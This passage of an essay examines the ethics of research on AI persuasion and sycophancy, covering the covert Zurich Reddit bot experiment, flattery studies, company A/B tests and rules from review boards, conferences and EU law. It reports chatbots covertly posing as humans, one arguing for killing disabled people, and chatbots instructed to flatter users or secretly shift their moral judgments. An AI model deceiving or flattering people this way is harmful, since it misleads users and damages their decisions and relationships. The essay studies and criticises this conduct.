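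The university also promised a detailed investigation, including of its own review process. That investigation was still open when Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* covered the case. By then the university said that the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and begun the experiment only afterwards, and that the researchers were therefore responsible for it. This is hard to reconcile with the formal warning, unless the warning went to someone who had stayed. It is unclear whether the university published its conclusions. Jaidka and Ahmed's June 2026 summary mentions the warning but no later penalty.

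### Whether the secrecy was necessary

The researchers argued that they could only test AI persuasion realistically on people who didn't know about the test. A propagandist wouldn't disclose that a comment came from a bot, so they would be measuring something else if they told participants. They added that users of this forum ask to hear opposing arguments, that a team member had checked every comment before posting it, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules.

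The point about realism has some merit, since people who know they are in a study may be more guarded than usual. But researchers can get consent and still withhold a lot of information. Hackenburg and colleagues obtained informed consent from everyone in their comparison of AI with expert debaters, but did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The Reddit experiment could add only the effect on people who did not know they were in a study.

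The experiment was not well designed even to measure persuasion. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *‘We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person or a program’*, point out that the researchers did not control for bots, trolls or deleted posts, so the AI may sometimes have been persuading other AI. A delta also records only what someone was willing to say in the thread, and the change of view may not last. The checks on comments don't seem to have worked well. The researchers wrote that none of the comments advocated harmful positions, but The Decoder reports that one bot argued for killing people born with severe disabilities.

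The moderators replied that they would have refused permission, and that researchers can study this subject without experimenting on people who haven't consented. They pointed to OpenAI, which had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum. That method is only a partial substitute, because OpenAI recruited testers to rate the arguments, and the arguments readers find persuasive may not be the ones that change a poster's mind.

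Their better argument is about harm to the forum itself. The university judged the risk by whether individuals might suffer trauma, but a forum for changing one's mind depends on people believing that the other users are real. In a post quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, Sara Gilbert of Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab asked whether users would still trust that they weren't talking to bots. Telling each affected person the truth afterwards can't repair that trust and may damage it further.

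The moderators also wanted the results withheld because they thought publication would reward the researchers and encourage others to do the same, not because someone might misuse the findings. Withholding the paper didn't keep the findings secret, since the press had already reported the success rates and Retraction Watch kept a copy of the draft. But the public lost a proper check of the results. The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025) notes that nobody may ever fully assess the claim that the AI outperformed humans. Withholding the paper may still have been worthwhile as a deterrent, since an academic who expects no publication has little reason to run such an experiment.

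### What participants in sycophancy experiments agree to

The Reddit bots mostly argued with people. Jaidka and Ahmed found disagreement or correction in 93% of the comments, although 73% also conceded a point or agreed in part. The case still matters for sycophancy research because both kinds of study have to withhold information from participants. People might discount what a chatbot told them if they knew it had instructions to take their side.

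Participants in Cheng's live chat didn't know about the chatbot's instructions until afterwards. They had agreed to take part in a study, but not specifically to let a chatbot flatter them. This is a mild form of deception, and the safeguards were much stronger than on Reddit. An ethics review board had approved the plan, and the researchers screened out all but fairly minor quarrels and told everyone at the end that the chatbot's verdict wasn't real.

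The three-week study, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, carried more risk. Participants gave informed consent and Stanford's board approved the work, but the researchers deliberately included situations, such as ending a friendship or coping with stress in an unhealthy way, where "uncritical validation could carry a real cost". The sycophantic chatbot's advice was more self-focused and less considerate of others than the other chatbots' advice, and its users reported stronger intentions to follow it. Some participants may therefore have treated friends worse because of a chatbot that the researchers had told to agree with its users, and those friends had not consented to the study.

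One defence is that the experiment added little to what people already encounter. GPT-4o tends to flatter users without special instructions, so a participant who already asked it for advice would have received much of the same treatment outside the study. That lowers the likely harm for regular users more than for people who would otherwise have asked a relative. This defence also can't replace consent. Arguing that Reddit was already full of undisclosed bots, for example, would not have made the Zurich researchers' experiment any more acceptable.

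### Whether a debriefing undoes the effect

Researchers who mislead participants usually debrief them afterward, explaining what the study was really about and correcting anything false. *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments* warns that a debriefing may satisfy a review board without repairing the harm, and calls the evidence that debriefing works "scant".

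Some of the evidence on debriefing is encouraging. In *Unringing the bell*, a study of false memories, 52% of participants believed in an event that had not happened. That figure fell to about 7% immediately after the debriefing and was 8% three days later. *Debriefing works* found that belief in fake news stories was also lower a week after a detailed debriefing.

In both studies, though, the researchers had a specific false claim to withdraw. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* tested a more diffuse kind of influence. In two experiments with 2,582 participants, people who wrote about social issues with an AI that suggested slanted wording moved towards the AI's position. Warning them about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect.

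Three weeks of affirmation from a chatbot seems closer to the slanted writing assistant than to a fake news story. When participants have discussed a single quarrel, a researcher can at least explain that the chatbot would have approved of whatever they had done. After 12 conversations, participants may be slightly less satisfied with their social lives, as the sycophantic group was. Learning how the chatbot worked may not change that, because their dissatisfaction isn't a belief about the chatbot.

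Nobody seems to have measured whether people's satisfaction recovered after the three-week study. Its main text describes neither a debriefing nor any follow-up after the final survey. The drop was small and may have disappeared within days of people returning to their usual habits, but researchers can't assume that it did.

A small experiment by Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, suggests that even five-minute conversations can shift people's moral judgments for at least two weeks. Fifty-three people in Hong Kong rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings. When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.1 on a nine-point scale, and was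 7.0 two weeks later.

The chatbot pushed people's ratings towards the middle of the scale, unless they started exactly there. Extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people repeat them, but Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out as the explanation. Their methods section describes no debriefing, so participants may have spent those two weeks unaware of what had influenced them. Influence can fade without any correction. In Hackenburg's study, most of the AI's persuasive effect had gone after five to ten months.

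Sycophancy researchers could borrow better methods from two other studies:

- In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), an AI argued for a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. Those participants then had a corrective conversation with GPT-4o and rated their belief a third time, so the researchers could measure whether the correction had worked.
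- *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) told people about the sponsored products in an AI's recommendations, then let them choose again between keeping a book and taking cash.

A sycophancy experiment could end with a conversation that presents the other person's side, then check on participants a month later. Testing whether this helps would take many people. Splitting the three-week study's sycophantic group of about 340 between a standard and a fuller debriefing would leave 170 in each half, enough to detect a difference of about *d* = 0.31 by the rule of thumb for A/B tests. The harm to be undone was only *d* = 0.20, and detecting a difference that small would take about 400 people per half. Researchers would have to flatter more than twice as many people for three weeks to learn how to undo the effect. It makes more sense to add the test to a large study that is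 going ahead anyway.

### Studying flattery without adding any

Researchers can avoid much of this problem by using methods that don't expose anyone to extra flattery, but most of these methods provide weaker evidence about cause and effect.

| Method | What it asks of people | What it can show about cause |
|---|---|---|
| Searching real conversations | Nothing new, though users rarely agree to the particular study | What tends to follow flattery, but not whether flattery caused it |
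| Simulated users | Nothing | What makes a model flatter, but not how people react |
| Donated chat logs | Sharing private and sometimes painful conversations | How a serious case developed, but not whether a different chatbot would have prevented it |
| Giving people a less sycophantic chatbot | Accepting less flattery than usual | What happens when flattery is reduced |

Anthropic's privacy-preserving search of Claude conversations is the best example of research on real conversations, because it captured things people had actually done, which is hard to do in a laboratory. But it is hard to tell from such conversations whether flattery changed people's behaviour, because users also influence how much a chatbot flatters them. UK AISI found that models agree more with users who sound certain, and people who are certain may be less likely to apologise whatever a chatbot tells them.

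Comparing users who got a chatbot's approval with users who didn't can be misleading. Suppose 100 users are sure they were right in a quarrel and 100 are not. The chatbot approves of 80 of the first group and 40 of the second. Whatever it says, 20% of the sure users and 60% of the unsure ones later apologise. Of the 120 users who got approval, 40 apologise, or 33%. Of the 80 who didn't, 40 apologise, or 50%. Approval appears to reduce apologies by 17 percentage points, although it has no effect. Researchers could compare users who sounded equally certain, but they can't adjust for differences that don't appear in the conversation.

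With simulated users, researchers can run a proper experiment on the model by changing one phrase in a user's message and checking whether the reply becomes more flattering. A second model can play a user in distress without putting anyone at risk. But the simulated user's reaction is only text from a language model, so it can't show whether a real person would apologise, come back the next day or stop calling a friend.

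Donated logs are most useful for the severe cases that no responsible researcher would try to produce. DelusionEval's replays of 18 people's conversations show that some models would have replied more safely. They don't show what those people would have done after a safer reply, and because everyone in the collection reported harm, it includes no similar, unharmed users for comparison.

The method in the table's last row is the most promising because it keeps random assignment but reduces people's exposure to sycophancy instead of increasing it. Researchers could recruit people who already ask an ordinary chatbot for personal advice and give half of them a version without the unwarranted validation. Ibrahim's team has already built a neutral chatbot of this kind. If the people given that version became more willing to apologise or happier with their friends, the experiment would show that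 everyday sycophancy had been having the opposite effect, without exposing anyone to more of it than usual.

This design can't show what happens to people who are new to chatbots, or what a more flattering model than today's would do. It could also deprive some participants of support they value, so it would still need consent and a way to leave. But it does show what would change if companies made their products less sycophantic, which is the question that matters most to regulators.

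### Experiments that companies run

Companies change what people see and measure how they react on a scale no university can match. For one week in 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of about 689,000 users to test whether seeing more or less positive posts would affect what they wrote, and found a slight effect. OpenAI's A/B test of its flattering update and Meta's test of an assistant trained to attract heart emojis took the same approach.

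Each of these was an experiment on people, whatever the company called it. The usual defence is that a company may release either version to everyone, so giving each version to some users to find out which is better can hardly be worse. This is a good argument when the company doesn't know which version is better for people and is trying to learn, but it is much weaker when the company already suspects one version is harmful or measures only whether users come back.

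The Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025) calls the Zurich experiment unethical because the researchers failed the people their bots may have manipulated, the groups the bots impersonated, the forum and other scientists. It also says that companies are probably running many more unethical AI experiments, with even less oversight than scientists have. Such misconduct by companies would not repair the researchers' failures. Some people still find it odd to criticise a university for testing persuasion when a company can test flattery on millions of users without asking them, especially if the university tests far fewer people and means to publish.

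Researchers also have a practical reason to hold themselves to a higher standard, because a covert experiment can leave other researchers without the access they need to check what companies are doing. The coalition says companies have cited fears of unethical research when restricting outside studies and threatening scientists, while continuing to experiment on their own users. Amy Bruckman, who studies online communities at the Georgia Institute of Technology, was among several scholars who worried that the uproar over Reddit could harm colleagues using conventional methods. The coalition wants regulators and the industry to support disclosure of experiments on the public, whether a scientist or a company runs them.

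## What research rules require and how they could change

Companies and universities experiment on users under different rules, and neither set does much about misuse of the results. In the United States, ethics boards are instructed to disregard most potential misuse when deciding whether to approve a sycophancy experiment. Conferences ask authors about misuse but often accept a sentence or two in reply. European law bans some manipulative products but exempts much of the research that could help someone design them.

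### Why ethics boards leave misuse out

The main US regulation on research with human participants is the Common Rule, which many federal agencies share. Under 45 CFR 46.111(a)(2), a board can approve a study only if the risks to participants are reasonable given the benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge the study may produce. Boards should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy, among those risks (Department of Health and Human Services, *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text*, 2018).

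Under this rule, a board reviewing Cheng's live chat could weigh the chance that a participant would get upset, and it could count the value of the results to the public. It was not supposed to weigh the chance that the maker of a companion app would read the results and make the app more flattering. In *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022), the department's advisory committee on research ethics, SACHRP, objected that AI research can harm people outside a study as well as benefit them, but that boards may count only the benefits.

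SACHRP had tried to draw the line more precisely a few months earlier, in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022). It advised boards to consider harm to outsiders that follows directly from the research or its publication, and to ignore harm that depends on a chain of later events. For example, a board reviewing a study of aggression in the younger brothers of juvenile offenders should consider whether the study might stigmatise their families, but not whether it might lead a government to force such families into prevention programmes.

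By that test, a fraudster who reads a sycophancy paper falls outside the board's review. SACHRP would count an infection that a relative catches from a participant, but not the strain on a family when a participant recovers slowly from surgery. A friend who never gets an apology because a chatbot took the participant's side is a harder case that falls between these two. The committee would also have boards review harm to outsiders only when it exceeds the ordinary risks of daily life, and the harm from most minor quarrels probably doesn't exceed them.

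A reader's comment on *Taking Seriously the Downstream Risks of Research*, a post by the head of PRIM&R, a professional body for research ethics, suggests a way around the clause. The reader argues that boards have to judge the importance of the knowledge, and that knowledge that will foreseeably hurt people has negative importance. But this would use one phrase in the rule to bring back what the rest of the same paragraph tells boards to leave out. SACHRP expects most boards to read the clause as barring them from considering even the harm that AI research does by reinforcing bias against a group.

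The same reader gives the best reason for keeping the clause. A discussion at a PRIM&R meeting showed that some review staff would regard research supporting gun control as harmful. A board member with strong views on AI regulation could treat a sycophancy study the same way. Boards also tend to lack the knowledge to judge whether a paper would help a manipulator. That depends largely on what companies already know, which a committee that exists to protect participants has no particular way to find out.

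### Research that boards barely see

Some of the most reusable work never reaches a review board because it involves no human participants. For example, a team can build a method for turning a model's sycophancy up or down without recruiting anyone.

Some experiments on people can also skip most of the review. The Common Rule exempts "benign behavioral interventions" with consenting adults, subject to conditions on how researchers record the data. The intervention must be brief, harmless and unlikely to have a significant lasting effect, and researchers must have no reason to expect participants to find it offensive or embarrassing. The regulation's examples include online games and puzzles, so an experiment like Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle could plausibly qualify. Under the exemption, researchers can mislead participants about the study's purpose only if the participants agreed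 beforehand to be misled. A one-session chat with a flattering chatbot might qualify with the right consent form, but a three-week study probably wouldn't count as brief.

A review board may waive informed consent only if the research poses no more than minimal risk, the waiver does not harm participants' rights or welfare, and the study could not practicably be done without it (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The Common Rule defines minimal risk by comparison with the risks of daily life. As flattery from commercial chatbots becomes more common, it therefore becomes easier to argue that an experiment with a flattering chatbot adds no unusual risk.

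The rule also covers only research that a federal agency conducts, funds or regulates. Universities often send privately funded studies to the same boards, but a company that uses its own money to test a new chatbot on its users usually doesn't need a board's approval.

### What conferences and journals ask

Most sycophancy papers go to computer science conferences, which ask about misuse. NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, asked authors in its 2025 checklist whether they had discussed possible negative effects on society and whether they had described safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. Authors could answer "no" or "not applicable" if they gave a reason. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), whose conferences publish much of the research on language models, asks authors in its checklist whether they have discussed their work's potential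 risks.

Conferences can enforce these rules, but they seldom reject papers on ethical grounds. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) reports that NeurIPS introduced ethics guidelines in 2021, then conditionally accepted several papers and rejected one on ethical grounds. ICLR, another machine learning conference, screened 190 papers that reviewers had flagged in 2023. Rejection also does little to prevent misuse, since authors have often posted the paper online before reviewers see it.

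*Science*, which published Cheng's experiments, expects researchers to share the data, code and materials that others need to check their conclusions, as Cheng's team mostly did. In 2003 its editors and those of other journals said they might change or decline a paper if its potential harm outweighed its benefits. But they were responding to fears of bioterrorism, and an editor trained to spot dangerous virus experiments may not recognize the potential for harm in a survey about apologies.

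The table compares what six sycophancy papers released with what their authors wrote about ethics or misuse.

| Paper | Released | Statement on ethics or misuse |
|---|---|---|
| *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* | Chatbot instructions, anonymised data, analysis code | Consent, board approval and debriefing; nothing on misuse |
| Naveed and Fain | Full instructions for all four chatbots | Consent and board approval; findings not meant to encourage sycophancy |
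| *SWAY* | A way to score sycophancy and an instruction that reduces it | Developers might train models to do well on a published test |
| *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* | Methods for adjusting separate sycophantic behaviours | Others could make models "more manipulatively agreeable" |
| *No Matter Who You Are* | A steering method | Names amplified sycophancy as a dual-use risk |
| *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* | Rewriting instructions and training settings | "Bad actors" could exploit vulnerable people; the published version's discussion omits this |

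In this small selection, the two papers that experimented on people mainly discussed the ethics of how participants were treated, while those that altered models discussed misuse more openly. This is consistent with the rules, because authors can cite a review board's approval for their treatment of participants, but that approval doesn't cover what readers might later do with the research.

The sentence in Naveed and Fain's paper goes a little further than most experiments do, but it describes what the researchers intend, not what a reader might do. According to the same ethics section, they kept to harmless policy topics so that the sycophantic chatbots would not influence participants' views. Yet the experiment was partly designed to test whether the chatbots had that influence. A statement of which results might help a designer would have been more useful, though there were few here because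 extra sycophancy did not make users like the chatbot more.

### What researchers do without a rule

From April to June 2022, Kaffee's team surveyed language technology researchers about misuse. Of the 48 who completed the survey, 77% considered dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always. The largest group, 31.8%, took no steps to prevent misuse of their work, while another 22.7% tried to choose tasks that seemed hard to misuse. Only 37.5% felt positive about their institution's support.

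These numbers are rough. A total of 256 people started the survey, and most who dropped out got little further than the questions about themselves. Nearly all the respondents worked in Europe or North America. Even if they were a random sample, the true share taking no steps could be anywhere from about 20% to 45%. As Kaffee and colleagues acknowledge, people interested in the topic of misuse were also more likely to finish, so the field as a whole may do less than the survey suggests. However, one respondent wrote, "Please don't ruin science," so not everyone who finished was sympathetic.

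The team used the answers to write an eight-question checklist. Five questions concern what others could do with a study's artefacts, including manipulating people through disinformation or polarisation. The other three ask whether the researchers used available resources to limit misuse, had training on the subject, and got their ethics board to review the artefacts for dual use.

The checklist would fit sycophancy research badly without changes. Almost any influence study could help a manipulator a little, so most authors would have to answer "yes" to the question about manipulation, and a reader would learn nothing from it. The examples include propagandists but leave out companies that want users to return. The question about ethics boards is awkward for American researchers, whose boards have instructions to ignore most dual use. It would be better to replace the tick with a paragraph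 explaining what each item in a release would let a reader do that they couldn't do before.

Kaffee and colleagues found that researchers think about misuse mostly while planning and writing, and less after submitting a paper. They argue that harm is often easier to identify once the research artefacts exist. In a sycophancy experiment, the obvious time to reconsider misuse is when the results arrive, because nobody can know beforehand whether users will notice a particular kind of flattery.

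In 2024, ACL's leadership asked its special interest groups for an overview of dual-use issues, which led to van Miltenburg's survey. Only 23 people on a mailing list of 400 to 500 replied. Some wanted authors to submit proposals to ethics boards, and others wanted as much work as possible to be open source so that outsiders could criticise it. Respondents also wanted to know more about how language models affect their users. The survey therefore includes influence studies as a way to address dual-use problems, though these studies can also create such problems.

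### What European law and company policies cover

The EU regulates AI products rather than research papers. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies if a system appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It applies even if the company did not intend the harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

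Ordinary sycophancy would seldom meet this test. A slight drop in users' willingness to apologise is hard to call significant harm, and a company that trained its model on user ratings could deny deliberately using any manipulative technique. A companion app that pressures a distressed user not to log off is a stronger case.

The Act exempts AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research, so a university's flattering chatbot and the paper describing the results probably fall outside it. If a company copied the design into a product, the ban could apply to the product. The Act also exempts testing before a system goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. A company comparing two versions of a live chatbot on its customers would therefore struggle to claim the exemption.

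The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers some behaviour that is more serious than flattery but not banned. The code is voluntary, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to assess their most capable models for four risks, including harmful manipulation, which the code defines as strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers. It mentions long exchanges and influence that people can't detect, both of which fit sycophancy. But the definition seems aimed at election interference, and a company could follow it carefully without checking whether its chatbot makes users worse at resolving family arguments.

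Companies' safety frameworks have moved in different directions. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories of severe risk it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, leaving the subject to its usage rules and other policies. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. That threshold concerns models powerful enough to change beliefs in high-stakes settings and cause severe harm, so everyday flattery would fall well below it.

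### Reviewing social effects before funding

Funders can ask about misuse before a study begins, though most ask about benefits. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) notes that applications to funders such as the US National Science Foundation emphasise public benefit and the needs of society, which gives applicants little reason to mention harm.

Stanford has tried a different approach, the Ethics and Society Review. According to *Ethics and Society Review*, a page from CASBS, the Stanford research centre that hosts it, applicants write a short statement of the main risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them. The funder first picks proposals on merit, then sends only those to a panel of faculty from different disciplines. Researchers get no money until they complete the process. *ESR* (2021) reports that the panel reviewed 41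 proposals in its first year and often raised dual use. Of the researchers surveyed, 58% said the review had influenced their project's design.

This review has probably covered one of the studies in the table. Stanford HAI's *Response to NSF's Request for Information on Research Ethics* (2024) says the university's AI institute requires the review for its research grants. One of those grants helped pay for the warning-label experiment. The experiment's paper mentions only the ethics board, so readers can't tell what the panel asked for or whether it made a difference. Adding a two-sentence summary of the panel's advice to each paper would take almost no effort.

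The three-week study of sycophantic chatbots might have gained more from such a review. A panel responsible for effects on society could have asked about the participants' friends, who had not consented, and about a follow-up to check whether any harm had faded. The follow-up would have cost the team money, and the review takes up faculty time and delays grants. The funder can enforce the review by withholding payment. But a panel that meets before the experiment can't judge the results, so it could only ask the team to plan what to release if the findings turn out to be sensitive. Teams that preregister their analyses could include the release plan in the same document.

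In her PRIM&R post, Elisa Hurley asks whether to delete the Common Rule's clause or set up separate reviews on the Stanford model. Separate reviews look better because a funder can choose panel members who know the AI industry, and it already has to make debatable judgments about which research deserves funding. SACHRP recommended something similar at the national level, asking the government to weigh harm to groups when it decides which AI projects to fund.

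### Telling developers first

When a finding concerns a particular product, it also makes sense for researchers to notify the developer some weeks before publishing, as people who find software flaws usually do. The team that found ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to be more sycophantic in their consumer versions could have sent each company its results and given it a month to correct mistakes or change the product. Readers would then have learned how the companies responded.

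Advance notice makes much less sense for findings about how people behave, which no company can patch. It would just give the largest developers a month of exclusive access to the findings. For the farewell experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, notice could even have backfired, because the companies would have learned before anyone else which farewell tactic worked best.

Giving developers advance notice also takes time, during which users stay exposed, and it gives a company a chance to threaten the researchers or prepare its publicity. No one currently enforces advance notice for sycophancy. A conference could ask authors whether and when they told the affected developers, but it should keep the notice period short and give companies no power to delay publication.

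### Restricting models and publishing remedies

The case for restricting access is strongest for reward models trained on users' reactions and for the large sets of conversations behind them. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) make a sensible distinction between prompts and transcripts in research on AI persuasion. They want researchers to publish their prompts and model versions in full, because small changes in wording can alter what a chatbot does. They suggest tiered access for transcripts, which often contain personal disclosures, with more sensitive material available to fewer people. They also want an independent board to advise on whether researchers should try to persuade people about a given subject.

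A rule requiring tiered access would have changed little for Hackenburg's team, which already withheld its raw conversations. It would have mattered more for Chai, which announced a public release of its reward models and users' conversations. Researchers studying harm could have applied for the data, but rival app makers would have been excluded. Someone would have to pay staff to check applications, and researchers without the backing of a well-known university might wait longer or be turned away. Universities could enforce the restriction through contracts with applicants, and conferences could make it a condition of acceptance. But Chai is a company and could publish without either, so the rule would not have bound it, even though its release was the clearest case for restricting access.

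A different rule would require researchers to publish a remedy along with any finding that could help a manipulator. *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, for instance, found that a chatbot could gain a user's trust by adapting to their opinion without complimenting them. The paper could have included a test that scores the two behaviours separately, so that a developer couldn't pass by removing only the praise. Developing the test might have taken a few extra months, and reviewers could have checked that it worked.

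Requiring a remedy every time would be a mistake, however. If *Science* had demanded one from Cheng's team, a warning label would have been the obvious candidate, and lawmakers might have adopted it on the journal's authority. The later experiment on labels found no reliable effect on users' judgment. The rule should therefore accept a measuring tool instead, or a plain statement that no tested remedy exists. Otherwise authors will attach weak remedies to get their papers published, and the public will learn about harms later.

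### Making companies disclose their tests

The rules discussed so far would mostly bind academics. Federal law already regulates a university's experiment on 800 volunteers more strictly than a company's experiment on a million customers, and new restrictions on publishing would widen the gap. Companies would keep learning how flattery affects users, while regulators and the public would know less. In a related question about personal data, SACHRP asks whether publicly funded research should meet a higher standard than commercial activity.

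Hurley answers that it should, because taxpayers fund research expecting it to serve the public. That is a fair reason for researchers to think about misuse, but it is also a reason to publish, since the public paid for the results. This is a strong objection to withholding findings but a weak one to withholding a trained reward model, which the public has little need to download.

Closing the gap requires rules for companies. A government could make developers of widely used chatbots file a signed report on any test on users that changes how agreeable the model is. They would have to state what they changed, how many people the test involved, what they measured and whether they looked for harm. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to record, before releasing its flattering GPT-4o update, that it had measured whether users came back but had no test for sycophancy, and someone would have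 had to sign that report despite the testers' doubts.

Such reports would also be dual-use, because a public list of which changes brought users back would be a better design guide than anything academics have published. Companies would also object, with some justification, that it gave away trade secrets. The regulator should therefore receive the full report, while the public gets the findings on harm and a description of what the company measured. Large companies run so many tests that the rule would also need to be limited, for example to tests with a minimum number of users or tests of changes made specifically to the model's tone or training rewards.

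Enforcement would be easier in Europe, where signatories to the code of practice already report their risk assessments to the Commission's AI Office. In the United States, a state attorney general can demand internal records during an investigation, but usually only after something has gone wrong. California's new requirement that companies assess companion chatbots before offering them to children is the closest existing model. Extending it to adults and asking companies what their own experiments found would be a smaller step than creating a new regulator.
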